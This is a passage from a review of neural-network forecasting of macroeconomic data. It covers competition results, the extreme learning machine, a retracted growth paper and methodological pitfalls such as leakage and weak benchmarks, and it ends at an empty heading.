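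Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros (2005), in *Linear models, smooth transition autoregressions, and neural networks*, came closer to testing Gonzalez's point about overfitting. They compared networks built by adding hidden units step by step with networks estimated by Bayesian regularization, which penalises large weights and lets the data determine the strength of the penalty. The penalised networks were more accurate at long horizons, so protection against overfitting does matter.

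In the same study, Teräsvirta and colleagues found that smooth transition autoregressions generally beat linear ones on 47 monthly series from the G7 countries, while the results for networks were mixed. They respecified each smooth transition model over time, which improved on several versions with a fixed design. Careful modelling therefore helped this simpler nonlinear model more clearly than it helped the networks.

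### A pool of ready-made hidden units

Kock and Teräsvirta avoided the problem of starting points with a method White proposed in 2006. Their software generated 600 hidden units with fixed random weights, much like the random functions that Kelly and colleagues later used for share returns. It then only had to choose a few of these units, along with six past values of the series, as variables in a linear regression.

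There were more candidate variables than months of data, so Kock and Teräsvirta compared three ways of choosing among them:

- QuickNet, White's own method, repeatedly adds the variable that is most strongly correlated with the errors that remain, then drops some of the chosen variables if this improves forecasts on parts of the data held back for checking.
- The marginal bridge estimator examines the variables one at a time and penalises every weight that differs from zero, which removes most of the variables.
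- Autometrics starts from large models and removes variables that are not statistically significant, following many different paths.

Kock and Teräsvirta also tested these methods on data generated by a neural network. They simulated 500 series from a network with two hidden units, originally fitted to sunspot numbers, and included both units in the pool of candidates. For forecasts one year ahead, the RMSE was higher than that of the true model by 11 per cent for Autometrics, 34 per cent for QuickNet, 46 per cent for the linear autoregression and 73 per cent for the marginal bridge estimator.

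The main test used monthly data on consumer prices and unemployment in the G7 and four Nordic countries. Most series started in the 1960s and ended in 2009, and the software made up to 240 forecasts of each series at each horizon.

#### Filtering implausible forecasts

Some of the networks' forecasts were absurd. For prices one month ahead, the average RMSE was 17 times that of the linear benchmark for the QuickNet models and 258 times for the Autometrics models. At twelve months, where each monthly forecast fed into the next, the Autometrics ratio was about ten billion. The main cause was pairs of nearly identical hidden units with large weights of opposite sign. On past data they almost cancelled each other out, but a small difference between them in a new month could produce an enormous forecast.

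Researchers use filters to replace extreme forecasts. Swanson and White introduced an "insanity filter" in their work on networks. Kock and Teräsvirta's version replaces a forecast with the latest observed value if the predicted change is larger than any change over the same number of months in the data used for fitting. Their second filter substitutes the forecast of a linear autoregression instead. With either filter, the one-month ratios for prices fell to about 1.04 for QuickNet and 1.07 for Autometrics. Stock and Watson, and Marcellino, also replaced extreme forecasts, so their results for networks already reflect such replacements.

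A filter is a fair part of a forecasting method because it uses only information available at the time. But a filtered network's accuracy comes partly from the simple forecast used when the network fails. The choice of replacement also matters. In the sunspot simulation, the no-change filter made even the linear model's five-year forecasts slightly worse, because a series with a regular cycle is unlikely to stay at its current level.

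#### Results for prices and unemployment

The next table gives the average ratio of each model's RMSE to the benchmark's at the twelve-month horizon, after the second filter. The benchmark is a linear autoregression of monthly changes that forecasts recursively, using each month's forecast to predict the next. A direct forecast uses a separate model for each horizon.

| Series and method | Linear | QuickNet | Marginal bridge | Autometrics |
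|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, changes, recursive | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Prices, changes, direct | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Prices, levels, direct | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Unemployment, changes, recursive | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Unemployment, changes, direct | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| Unemployment, levels, direct | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.20 |

The best network for prices had an RMSE 31 per cent below the benchmark's, but a linear autoregression achieved a 27 per cent reduction by forecasting directly. The network's RMSE was about 6 per cent lower than that model's. The network was also close to linear, since the marginal bridge estimator had kept all six past values and an average of only 1.2 hidden units. For unemployment, no method of building a network beat the linear benchmark on average at any horizon.

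Autometrics was the best method at finding a network in the simulation but usually the worst on the economic series. Kock and Teräsvirta concluded that it does very well when the pool contains a model that fits well, and poorly otherwise. This is fairly strong evidence that the search for weights does not fully explain the networks' poor results, because Autometrics could recover a strong nonlinear relationship from simulated data but did not find one that improved unemployment forecasts.

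The results for individual countries show how misleading a single series can be. In twelve-month forecasts made directly from levels, the Autometrics network's RMSE was 47 per cent below the benchmark's for Japanese prices but 57 per cent above it for Italian prices. Even the Japanese result does not favour the network, because the direct linear model did almost as well and the no-change forecast did better, with an error 51 per cent below the benchmark's.

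### Forecasting through a crisis

In a second paper, *Forecasting performance of three automated modelling techniques during the economic crisis 2007–2009*, Kock and Teräsvirta (2011) forecast industrial production in the same eleven countries from July 2007. They enlarged the pool to 1,200 hidden units for most countries and used the latest twelve years of data, so that older data would not slow the models' adjustment.

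Filtering was again essential. After the second filter, the networks' recursive forecasts ranged from 1 per cent better to 5 per cent worse than the linear benchmark at one month, and from 2 to 11 per cent worse at twelve months. At twelve months, a forecast of no change was best, with an RMSE 7 per cent below the benchmark's. Filtering also has a drawback at such a time, because it would reject a correct forecast of an unprecedented fall.

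Japan, where production fluctuated heavily, is only an apparent exception. QuickNet's one-month forecasts had an RMSE 25 per cent below the linear model's. But applying the first filter to the linear model's own forecasts cut its error by 22 per cent, so most of the network's lead came from a few extreme linear forecasts. A test that compared the ranks of the errors, which gives less weight to extreme ones, found no significant advantage for QuickNet. At twelve months, QuickNet's recursive forecasts were 36 per cent worse than the benchmark.

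In *Macroeconomic forecasting during the Great Recession*, Marcellino and Mogliani (2015) also found that, on average, nonlinear models did not outperform standard linear ones in a large quarterly data set for OECD countries, even during the recession.

### The forecasting competitions

Business forecasters also compare methods through open competitions. The best known are the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began with a contest published in 1982. The organisers typically release the earlier part of each time series, and entrants submit forecasts for the withheld months or years. Specialists can therefore prepare their own methods but cannot adjust them after seeing the outcomes.

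Hill, O'Connor and Remus (1996) fitted networks to series from the first M competition under its original rules. The networks were significantly more accurate than the traditional methods on monthly and quarterly data. However, the outcomes had been public for years, so the test lacked the main safeguard of a live competition.

The third competition, M3, covered 3,003 series, 731 of them macroeconomic, and its results were published in 2000. Its main findings, as summarised by Lemke and Gabrys (2008), were that complex methods did not necessarily beat simple ones, that the ranking of methods depended on the horizon and the measure of accuracy, and that combined forecasts were better on average than single methods. The only neural network entered was less accurate overall than damped-trend exponential smoothing, which updates an estimate of the level and trend with each new observation and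 lets the trend fade out over the forecast period.

M3 included only one neural network, which was too few to represent the field, so a follow-up competition, NN3, was aimed at researchers who worked with networks and related methods. *Advances in forecasting with neural networks?* (Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos, 2011) reports the results. NN3 used monthly industry series from M3 with their identities hidden. Several entries beat the M3 network, but only one network beat damped-trend smoothing. A new statistical method was the most accurate overall, although a network did best on the short seasonal series, which the organisers had considered the hardest.

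Kock and Teräsvirta chose their type of network partly because it came first overall in a comparison of machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly M3 series. In 2018 the organisers of the M competitions tested such methods against eight traditional statistical ones on the same number of monthly M3 series, and the statistical methods were more accurate at every horizon.

The fourth competition, M4, also took place in 2018 and gave networks their first clear success in these competitions. It had 100,000 series, of which about 19,000 were macroeconomic. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent network. The smoothing part estimated the level and seasonal pattern of each series separately. After removing these, Smyl trained the network on many series together, so its weights did not depend on the short history of any one series. On the competition's percentage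 measure, the hybrid's error was nearly 10 per cent below that of a simple average of three smoothing methods. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than that average.

Later M competitions moved away from macroeconomics. M5, in 2020, covered daily sales at Walmart, and most of its leading entries used decision trees instead of neural networks. M6, which ended in 2023, covered share prices and investment funds.

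### What the competitions can tell a macroeconomic forecaster

Macroeconomic series made up about a quarter of M3 and a fifth of M4, so the overall rankings mostly reflect company sales, industry figures, financial data and population statistics. Many business series have a strong seasonal pattern, and a method can gain a lot of accuracy by modelling it well. Statistical agencies usually remove the seasonal pattern from GDP and unemployment data before publication, so methods can't gain accuracy that way on those series.

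Entrants in M3 and M4 also forecast each series from its own past, and knew too little about what it measured to add related data. They could not use the yield spread to forecast GDP growth, for example, although the larger gains in the single-country studies came with inputs of this kind. A network's defeat in M3 is therefore weak evidence about how networks perform with good leading indicators, and a victory in M4 does not show that a network would improve on a central bank's forecast.

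The measure of error differs too, because M3 and M4 mainly scored percentage errors in the level of a series. If GDP grows by 2 per cent in a year, a forecast of its level that is 1 per cent too low counts as a small error, but it misses about half of the year's growth. The competitions also scored only one set of forecasts for each series, made at a single date. Economists usually test their models at many successive dates, which shows how accuracy changes between expansions and recessions.

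Smyl's approach of training one network on many series is relevant to macroeconomists because it addresses the shortage of data. A country has only one history of quarterly GDP, but a network could learn from the histories of dozens of countries. The gain would probably be smaller than in M4, since there are far fewer GDP series and many of the countries go through the same recessions.

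## Growth studies that report almost perfect fits

During the 2010s several short papers reported that a neural network could reproduce GDP growth, or a related figure, from a few annual indicators with very small errors. The highest R², or share of variation explained, was 0.9841, in a paper that a journal has since retracted. By comparison, the best network of Moody and colleagues left 64 per cent of the variation in twelve-month production growth unexplained. Even without the retraction, there are statistical reasons to doubt that so close a fit means accurate forecasts.

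### Small errors on an easy target

In *Application of artificial neural networks in tendency forecasting of economic growth*, Feng and Zhang (2014) forecast the share of services in the economy of the Chinese province of Zhejiang, rather than its growth rate. The network forecast shares of 32.305, 32.174 and 32.114 per cent for 1995, 1996 and 1997, with relative errors of 0.64, −0.08 and −0.27 per cent. It was more accurate than GM(1,1), a model that fits an exponential curve to the running total of a series.

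The reported errors imply that the actual shares were 32.1, 32.2 and 32.2 per cent in 1995, 1996 and 1997. Repeating the previous year's share would have given errors of −0.31 per cent in 1996 and zero in 1997. The average size of these two errors is 0.16 per cent, against 0.18 for the network, so a forecast that needed no model did just as well.

### Four papers on the extreme learning machine

Four other papers used the extreme learning machine, a quick way of fitting a network. Sokolov Mladenovic, Milovancevic and colleagues (2016) used trade figures in a three-page paper, *Economic growth forecasting by artificial neural network with extreme learning machine*. *Physica A*, a statistical physics journal, published the other three in a single volume. Milačić, Jović and colleagues (2017), in *Application of artificial neural network with extreme learning machine for economic growth*, used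 the value added by each sector of the economy (its output minus the goods and services it used up). Kordanuli, Barjaktarović and colleagues (2017), in *Appraisal of artificial neural network for forecasting of economic parameters*, forecast GDP and the Hirschman–Herfindahl index, a measure of how far a few firms dominate a market. Markovic, Petkovic and colleagues (2017), in *Soft computing prediction of economic growth based in science and technology factors*, used ten indicators of research and innovation.

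| Study | Target | Inputs | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolov Mladenovic and colleagues | GDP growth | Trade, imports, exports | Network fitted by backpropagation |
| Milačić and colleagues | GDP growth | Value added in agriculture, manufacturing, industry and services | Network fitted by backpropagation |
| Kordanuli and colleagues | GDP, market concentration | Value added in agriculture and industry, government consumption, fixed investment, fertility rate | Network fitted by backpropagation |
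| Markovic and colleagues | GDP growth | Research spending, researchers, technicians, journal articles, patents, trademarks, high-technology exports | Genetic programming, another network, fuzzy logic |

The extreme learning machine came first in all four. The abstracts of the three *Physica A* papers give no error figures, mention no test period and do not state whether the years were divided in order or at random. A random division would let a network learn from the years on either side of a test year.

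### Random hidden units and an exact fit

Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006), in *Extreme learning machine*, proposed the method because backpropagation is slow and can stop at a poor set of weights. It takes three steps:

1. Draw the weights inside every hidden unit at random and leave them fixed.
2. Compute each hidden unit's output for each observation, and arrange the results in a table H with one row per observation and one column per unit.
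3. Choose the output weights λ that minimise the squared errors between Hλ and the actual outcomes.

The third step is an ordinary linear regression, so the software does not have to search for the weights. Huang and colleagues reported that the method could be thousands of times faster than backpropagation and that it usually forecast well on their test problems.

The method was not entirely new. In *Comments on "The Extreme Learning Machine"*, Wang and Wan (2008) traced its main idea to work by Broomhead and Lowe in 1988 and by Yoh-Han Pao and colleagues in the 1990s, and argued that the method needed no new name. In a published reply, Huang objected that Lowe had randomised only part of each hidden unit. Kock and Teräsvirta use a similar idea in their pools of ready-made hidden units.

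In the 2006 paper, Huang and colleagues proved that a network with N random hidden units can fit N different observations with zero error. This is the paper's most important result for economists with short series. The proof does not require any connection between the inputs and the outcomes. With 20 years of data and 20 hidden units, the network would reproduce GDP growth perfectly from rainfall or football scores. Huang and colleagues expected far fewer hidden units than observations in most uses, but economists working with annual data can easily have nearly as many.

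Suppose growth was 3 per cent in a year when some indicator, x, stood at 1, and 1 per cent in a year when it stood at 2. Network A has the random hidden units G(x − 1) and G(2 − 2x), where G is the logistic function, and its output weights, fitted by least squares, are 0.47 and 5.53. Network B has the random hidden units G(4x − 10) and G(1 − x), and its fitted weights are −5.21 and 6.03.

| Indicator | Actual growth | Network A | Network B |
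|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Not yet known | 0.5 | −3.9 |

Both networks have an R² of 1 on the first two years. For the third year, one forecasts slow growth and the other a deep recession, and the data give no reason to prefer either forecast.

An R² can also be high without an exact fit. If a linear regression has a constant and k inputs that are unrelated to growth, its expected R² on n observations is k/(n − 1). With ten such inputs and 20 years of data, the expected R² is 10/19, or about 0.53. Markovic and colleagues used ten inputs, and a network with hidden units is more flexible than this regression, so only an out-of-sample R² is informative.

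### Inputs that are parts of GDP

Even a proper test period would not make up for inputs that already contain the outcome. National accountants define GDP by the identity

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

where C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government consumption, X is exports and M is imports. Sokolov Mladenovic and colleagues used X and M. Kordanuli and colleagues used G and fixed investment, which makes up most of I.

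Take an economy with a GDP of 100, in which the five components change in one year as follows:

| Component | First year | Second year | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 60 | 61.2 | +1.2 |
| Investment | 20 | 21.0 | +1.0 |
| Government consumption | 20 | 20.2 | +0.2 |
| Exports | 30 | 31.5 | +1.5 |
| Imports (subtracted) | 30 | 30.9 | −0.9 |
| GDP | 100 | 103.0 | +3.0 |

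A model given all five changes can add them to get growth of 3.0 per cent. This is not a forecast, because the second-year figures become available only after the year ends. A model given two or three of the components can calculate part of the growth in the same way.

Sector value added raises the same problem, since statisticians also calculate GDP by summing value added across all industries and adding taxes on products minus subsidies. Markić, Bijakšić and Bevanda (2017), in *Neural Networks in Forecasting Economic Growth as a Convergence Indicator*, reproduce this calculation for Bosnia and Herzegovina. In 2015, value added was 23,524 million convertible marks and taxes minus subsidies were 5,015 million, which add up to the GDP of 28,540 million, apart from rounding.

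The identity is less direct when the inputs are percentages of GDP, as they are in the study by Markić and colleagues and, by Asgher's account below, in the one by Kordanuli and colleagues. Sector shares add up to about the same total whether the economy grows or shrinks, so their sum does not reveal growth. But each share still depends on GDP. If government consumption stays at 20 while GDP falls from 100 to 95, its share rises from 20 to 21.1 per cent, and a network can learn to associate that rise with a recession. Nobody can calculate this year's share before this year's GDP is known, so it cannot be used to forecast this year's growth.

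The problem is smaller for the science indicators, most of which are not components of GDP. But high-technology exports are part of X, and research spending is again measured as a share of GDP. Customs offices publish monthly figures for goods exports and imports before the GDP estimate appears, so a forecaster could use them to estimate growth in the current quarter. A test of those estimates would have to use the figures available at the time.

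Lagging every input by a year would remove the difficulty but would probably make the fit much worse. Markić and colleagues instead trained three additional networks to forecast the shares of agriculture, industry and services, and passed those forecasts to a fourth network that converts shares into growth. This avoids using actual shares from the year being forecast, but errors in the first three networks carry over into the fourth. Their data covered only 2000 to 2015. They describe reserving 15 per cent of the data for testing as usual, which would leave two or three years to judge the result.

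### Rivals that could not settle the question

Only comparison with a simple benchmark can show whether a network is worth using at all, and the table of the four papers lists no such benchmark among the rival methods. Comparing an extreme learning machine with backpropagation shows only which procedure fits a network better. Asgher (2020), in *Comparison of Machine Learning and Time Series Models for Economic Growth Forecasting*, a thesis at the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics, notes that most of this literature compares only these two ways of training a network.

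Asgher supplied the missing benchmarks for Pakistan, using quarterly data from 1981 to 2019 and similar inputs, including exports, imports, investment, remittances and the exchange rate. The target was an index of manufacturing production, used as a proxy for economic growth. Asgher compared a neural network and another machine-learning method with a random walk, an autoregression and an autoregressive distributed lag model. The last of these, a linear regression on past values of the target and on current and past values of the other series, had the smallest errors.

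Comparing networks only with each other does not show whether they forecast better than linear models, and other studies that include linear models have reached different results. According to *Deep Learning for Multi-Country GDP Prediction* (2024), Widjaja and colleagues found in 2023 that a linear regression on four indicators forecast Indonesia's quarterly growth more accurately than a network did. In 2020, da Costa and colleagues found that a network forecast Brazil's growth more accurately than several standard time-series models.

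A study of annual indicators can show an association within its sample if it uses enough observations and few enough weights. For example, countries or years with more patents may also have had faster growth. This may interest an economist who studies the sources of growth, but growth could lead to more patents rather than the reverse, or both could depend on something else.

### The retraction

Karanikić and colleagues reported the R² of 0.9841 in a paper first published in *Quality & Quantity* in March 2016. They used an extreme learning machine to predict GDP growth from the number of European patents granted in each field of technology. They reported an R² of 0.7956 for an ordinary neural network and 0.7561 for genetic programming.

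The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the paper on 7 February 2019 because the "validity of the content of this article cannot be verified". The editor also cited evidence of substantial text overlap with other articles and of manipulation of peer review and authorship, but did not report a specific error in the calculation of the R². All the authors disagreed with the retraction.

*Quality & Quantity* retracted two other papers on technology and growth in the same year, which are easy to confuse with the studies above because their titles are similar. One *Retraction Note* (2019), also dated 7 February, concerns a paper that used fuzzy logic by Mladenović, Milovančević and Sokolov-Mladenović, who also disagreed with the retraction. A *Retraction Note* from September 2019 concerns a paper by Marković, Mladenović and Milovančević. Marković reported being listed as an author without knowing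 it.

These retractions are not evidence about papers in other journals, even when the same author's name appears on them. IDEAS, an index of economics papers, marks all three articles as retracted in its list of works that cite Feng and Zhang. It shows no such label on the papers by Milačić, Kordanuli, Markovic and their colleagues, or on Feng and Zhang's own. The computer-science index dblp also shows no retraction label on its entry for Sokolov Mladenovic and colleagues.

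### Later growth studies with sounder designs

Pooling countries is one way to get around the shortage of annual data. Malte Jahn of the Hamburg Institute of International Economics first tried this with 15 industrialised economies from 1996 to 2016. His working paper, *Artificial neural network regression models* (Jahn, 2018), reports much more accurate predictions from a network than from a corresponding linear model. *Artificial neural network regression models in a panel setting* (Jahn, 2020) extended the data to 24 economies from 1992 to 2016, about 600 observations of annual growth. It compared the network with conventional panel models, which estimate one relationship from many countries at once, and tested the predictions on 2017, the year after the fitting data ended.

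The network again did better, mainly because it could fit a time trend of any shape. Forecasters always know the calendar year in advance, so using it as an input involves no leakage. But a curve that bends to follow the 2009 recession does not predict the next one, and its direction beyond the last year of data depends on the shape of the hidden units. The test also covers only one year, in which the 24 economies shared many influences.

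*Forecasting with Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (2024) trained a network on every European Union member except Portugal, then used it to forecast a rescaled measure of Portugal's GDP level from 2015 to 2023. The network's RMSE was 0.060, compared with 0.083 for a linear regression fitted only to Portuguese data. A linear model trained on the same European data and by the same method as the network had the highest RMSE, 0.128, so the larger data set alone does not explain the network's lead. The comparison did not include a no-change forecast, which is a demanding benchmark for the level of GDP.

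*Temporal Disaggregation of GDP* (2025) tested four models on quarterly growth, using an expanding window that started at half the sample, and reported no fits near 0.98. The models received indicators from the same quarter, which made their task easier than forecasting ahead. Even so, every model had an out-of-sample R² below 0.23 for Germany, the United Kingdom and China. An R² of 0.23 corresponds to a typical error of 88 per cent of the standard deviation of growth, compared with 13 per cent for an R² of 0.9841.

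## What reviews of the literature found wrong with the studies

Reviewers had complained for two decades about comparisons between neural networks and other forecasting methods before the growth studies with near-perfect fits appeared. Chatfield (1993) asked whether the method was a breakthrough or a passing fad in the subtitle of *Neural networks*, a three-page editorial in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Chatfield and Faraway later cited the editorial in their work on the airline data for its discussion of statistically flawed comparisons.

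Two broad surveys from the 1990s were cautious. Hill and colleagues, in *Artificial neural network models for forecasting and decision making* (1994), found networks about as accurate overall as statistical methods. Zhang, Patuwo and Hu, in *Forecasting with artificial neural networks* (1998), saw a great deal of promise but wrote that researchers were still unsure how the main design choices affected accuracy. Coakley and Brown, in *Artificial Neural Networks in Accounting and Finance* (2000), reported that Zhang and colleagues drew on 21 articles about building networks and 11 comparing them with statistical methods, and that the advice in these articles sometimes conflicted.

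### Grading the studies

Adya and Collopy (1995), in *Does AI Research Aid Prediction?*, graded studies before counting them, so that careless studies would not get the same weight as careful ones. They found 51 studies that used neural networks for business forecasts and predictions, and judged each study's test and network separately. A sound test compared the network with a well-accepted model, used outcomes that had not been used to fit it, and covered more than forty forecasts. A network was well built if its designers had tried different numbers of layers and hidden units, varied the settings that control how fast the weights change, and used enough representative data.

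| | Network did better | Network did not do better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound test, well-built network | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Sound test, flawed network | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| Flawed test | not counted | not counted | 24 |

Nearly half the studies lacked a sound test. Adya and Collopy also set aside nine soundly tested studies in which a flawed network did not do better, because the fault could lie with the person who built it. They kept the 13 in which a flawed network did better, reasoning that a method that succeeds despite poor construction deserves some credit. This selection is reasonable for deciding whether networks can ever help, but it inflates the success rate. Networks succeeded in 16 of the 18 studies kept (89 per cent), but in 16 of all 27 studies with a sound test (59 per cent).

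*How Effective are Neural Networks at Forecasting and Prediction?* (1998), the final version of their review and the one later researchers usually cite, applied eleven guidelines to 48 studies. Eleven studies passed on both the test and the network, and eleven more had a sound test and a positive result despite a flawed network. Of these 22 studies, 18 (82 per cent) favoured networks. But the second eleven were included partly because they favoured networks, so all of them count towards the 18, which leaves only seven from the first eleven. Kourentzes and Crone give the success rate among the valid studies as 73 per cent, which would be eight out of eleven. Even if the first eleven had split evenly, the combined figure would still have been 75 per cent.

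Meeting the guidelines did not guarantee quality either. One of the five studies that passed on both counts in 1995 was by Tang, de Almeida and Fishwick, who reported that networks forecast better than Box–Jenkins models 12 and 24 months ahead. Faraway and Chatfield examined its treatment of the airline data and found that it gave few details of how the networks had been fitted, and that some of them apparently had more weights than there were observations. Three of the other four studies were about salinity in Chesapeake Bay, students' grades and companies in financial distress, so they are weak evidence about GDP or inflation.

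### The Lancaster survey

Kourentzes and Crone, at Lancaster University, recorded 42 features of each of the 126 papers they reviewed, wherever the papers gave enough information. The percentages below, a selection of their findings, do not all have the same base because some papers contained no experiments.

| Practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared the network with another kind of model | 85 per cent |
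| Included a no-change forecast | 5 papers |
| Did not explain how they divided the data | 29 per cent |
| Reported how they scaled the inputs | 21 per cent |
| Used fewer than five series | over 70 per cent |
| Stated clearly that they forecast from successive dates | 3 papers |
| Reported more than one random start | 10 papers |

Networks outperformed the benchmarks in 70 per cent of the papers. Kourentzes and Crone then kept only the papers with a valid evaluation and either more than ten series or forecasts from successive dates. Networks did better in nine of the 14 that remained, or 64 per cent.

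Some of those nine successes are modest. In one, on retail demand, the networks were only marginally more accurate, and the researchers recommended exponential smoothing because it was simpler. Another, on wind-farm output, compared its network with a search for similar past episodes, and two used the same data from the first M competition. Only two of the 14 papers, by Heravi and colleagues and by Teräsvirta and colleagues, were specifically about macroeconomic series, and networks did not have the smaller errors overall in either. The success rate of 64 per cent therefore comes from other kinds of data, such as share prices, company earnings and textile sales.

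### Weak benchmarks and unequal inputs

A network can outperform a linear model because the linear model was poorly chosen. Faraway and Chatfield cite a 1996 study by Park and colleagues, who compared a network with a linear model on the annual number of sunspots. The linear model was an AR(2) from the 1970 edition of a standard textbook, but a later edition states that an AR(2) almost certainly does not fit the series adequately. Faraway and Chatfield would have used an autoregression with lags of up to nine years, or a simple nonlinear model.

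A no-change forecast requires no computation, and Kourentzes and Crone argue that a forecaster has no reason to use a complicated model that cannot beat it. Tkacz's networks for Canadian growth were significantly better than linear models but no better than a no-change forecast. Without the no-change comparison, a reader would see only the first result. A fair test also compares the network with an autoregression that has a sensible number of lags and is refitted as often as the network.

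Unequal inputs are harder to spot. Suppose an autoregression for GDP growth has an RMSE of 1.00, and a network with the same past values plus the yield spread has an RMSE of 0.85. The network appears to have cut the error by 15 per cent. But if a linear regression with the same inputs as the network has an RMSE of 0.88, then 12 of those 15 points come from the spread and only 3 from the hidden units. A researcher who leaves out this regression would wrongly credit the network with the whole reduction.

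One remedy is to give both models the same inputs, as Church and Curram did, but this can be unfair to the network if the researcher chose the inputs with a linear regression, which Kourentzes and Crone describe as the most common systematic method. If very low and very high values of an input both reduce growth, the input may have no linear correlation with growth, and the regression will discard it. It is fairer to start with the same list of candidate inputs and select from it separately for each model, using only the training and validation data.

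### Choosing the network on the test set

Designing a network involves choosing inputs, hidden units, starting weights and a stopping point, so a researcher can easily produce a hundred versions. If the researcher reports the version that forecasts the test set best, the test set has become a validation set. Faraway and Chatfield note that some analysts choose networks this way and then need a third portion of data for an unbiased test. Kourentzes and Crone found that 29 per cent of papers did not include details of how the data were divided, so readers cannot tell whether a third portion was used in those studies.

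A calculation with 100 equally good forecasters shows how large the effect can be. Their errors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, so each forecaster's true mean squared error is 1. Measured over only ten quarters, however, it will be well below 1 for some and well above for others. The next table gives the average score of the best forecaster in a group.

| Number of forecasters | Best score over 10 quarters | Best score over 40 quarters |
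|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

When 100 equally accurate models are tested over ten quarters, the best one will, by luck, show about a quarter of its true mean squared error. Its RMSE will look less than half as large as it really is. Over the next ten quarters, its expected mean squared error will return to the true value. Testing over forty quarters reduces this bias but does not remove it.

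Networks fitted to the same data make similar errors, since none of them predicts an oil shock or a banking crisis, so the best one's measured error understates its true error by less than it would if their errors were independent. But even if the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.9, the best of 100 over ten quarters will have a measured mean squared error only about 0.6 times its true value. The best of Gonzalez's 800 networks may have owed much of its lead to luck, as its mean absolute error almost doubled between the validation and test quarters.

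Scores based on past data do not reliably show which network will forecast best. Kourentzes and Crone report that Qi and Zhang found no connection between networks' rankings on the Akaike and Bayesian criteria and their forecasting accuracy, at least for networks with up to five lags and five hidden units.

White published a statistical remedy, the "reality check", in 2000. It uses resampled data to estimate how far the best of many models would appear to beat the benchmark if none were actually better. The best model counts as better only if its lead exceeds that estimate. The method works only if the researcher includes every model tried, even those left out of the paper.

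### Short tests

Luck also affects a single network's results if the test is short. Faraway and Chatfield's network with one hidden unit narrowly beat the Box–Jenkins model over the last 12 months of the airline data. When they started the test six months earlier, which also left slightly less data for fitting, the Box–Jenkins model's RMSE was still 18 thousand passengers, but the network's was 38 thousand.

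Researchers can enlarge a test by using more series or by forecasting from many successive dates. Most of the papers in the Lancaster survey did neither, and half used no more than two series. Adya and Collopy's minimum of more than forty forecasts requires over ten years of quarterly data for a single series. Many economic studies use fewer forecasts, which makes a significance test such as Diebold and Mariano's more necessary.

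A model can also look best by luck because of the choice of error measure. In Heravi and colleagues' study, for example, which model was most accurate at short horizons depended on the measure. Kourentzes and Crone counted 192 different measures in the 126 papers they reviewed, and 47 per cent of the papers used only one. Researchers can guard against lucky results by naming the main measure before they see the results and reporting the others as well.

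### Information from the future

Reviewers in business forecasting largely overlooked the use of revised data. Kourentzes and Crone included 42 features in their survey but not the data vintage, the version of the data available on a given date. This is probably because most of the series they covered, such as share prices and electricity demand, are not revised in the way GDP is. Revised data give a network the greatest advantage when it uses indicators that statisticians later rebuilt to fit history, while its benchmark uses only past values of the target. Testing both models on the vintages available at the time of each forecast removes this advantage.

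Data leakage can also come from the researcher's own handling of the data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined studies that predicted civil wars. In those studies, complex machine-learning models had seemed far more accurate than logistic regression, a much older linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better.

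#### Splitting

In many uses of machine learning, researchers assign observations to the training and test sets at random. With a time series, this puts the quarters on either side of a test quarter into the training set. Suppose that growth in each quarter is pure chance, so that no one can forecast growth over the coming year. The coming year's growth measured from the second quarter still shares three of its four quarters with the figure measured from the first quarter, and three with the figure measured from the third. The average of those two figures explains 75 per cent of the variation in the one between them.

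If the data are not divided by date, the test set can contain quarters that neighbour those in the training set. A network can exploit this when its inputs change slowly. Interest rates, for example, are usually similar in neighbouring quarters, so the network can do well on the test by giving similar forecasts for similar rates. This leakage tends to favour the network over a linear model, which has less freedom to memorise individual episodes. The remedy is to divide the data by date. For year-ahead forecasts, the training set also has to end a year before the first forecast date, because the outcomes of later observations were not yet known then.

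#### Scaling

Researchers usually rescale a network's inputs to a fixed range such as 0 to 1. Suppose growth ranged from −1 to 3 per cent in the training years and fell to −8 per cent in the test years. Scaling with the range of the whole sample maps the training years to values between 0.64 and 1, so the empty space below 0.64 carries information about the coming collapse. Scaling with the training range alone maps the collapse to −1.75, far outside the values used in training, which is the situation a real forecaster would have faced.

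Lachtermacher and Fuller proposed a legitimate way to leave room for extreme values. According to Kourentzes and Crone, they scaled the historical data to a narrower range than the hidden units require, without using future data. Only about a fifth of the papers in the survey reported their scaling, so readers can rarely tell which method the researchers used.

#### Smoothing

Smoothing can leak far more. A centred three-quarter average replaces each quarter's growth with the average of that quarter, the one before and the one after. If growth in three successive quarters is 1, 2 and 6 per cent, the smoothed figure for the middle quarter is 3. A model given this figure and the first two quarters' growth can compute the third exactly, as 3 × 3 − 1 − 2 = 6. A model given only the smoothed figure can still explain a third of the variation in next quarter's growth when growth is pure noise.

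Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2023), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, warn against smoothing, scaling or decomposing a whole series before dividing it into training and test sets. Decomposition splits a series into slow and fast movements, and some researchers then fit a separate network to each. These methods usually use data from both sides of each date, so they leak information from later dates, as a centred average does. To avoid this, a forecaster has to repeat the steps at every forecast date with only the data available then. The forecasts usually become less accurate, because a smoother has only earlier data to use at the end of the sample, where the forecast starts.

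Information about the outcome also leaks into a forecast when an input is itself part of GDP, as in some of the growth studies, or when a pretrained model was trained on data from the test period.

### Unreported settings

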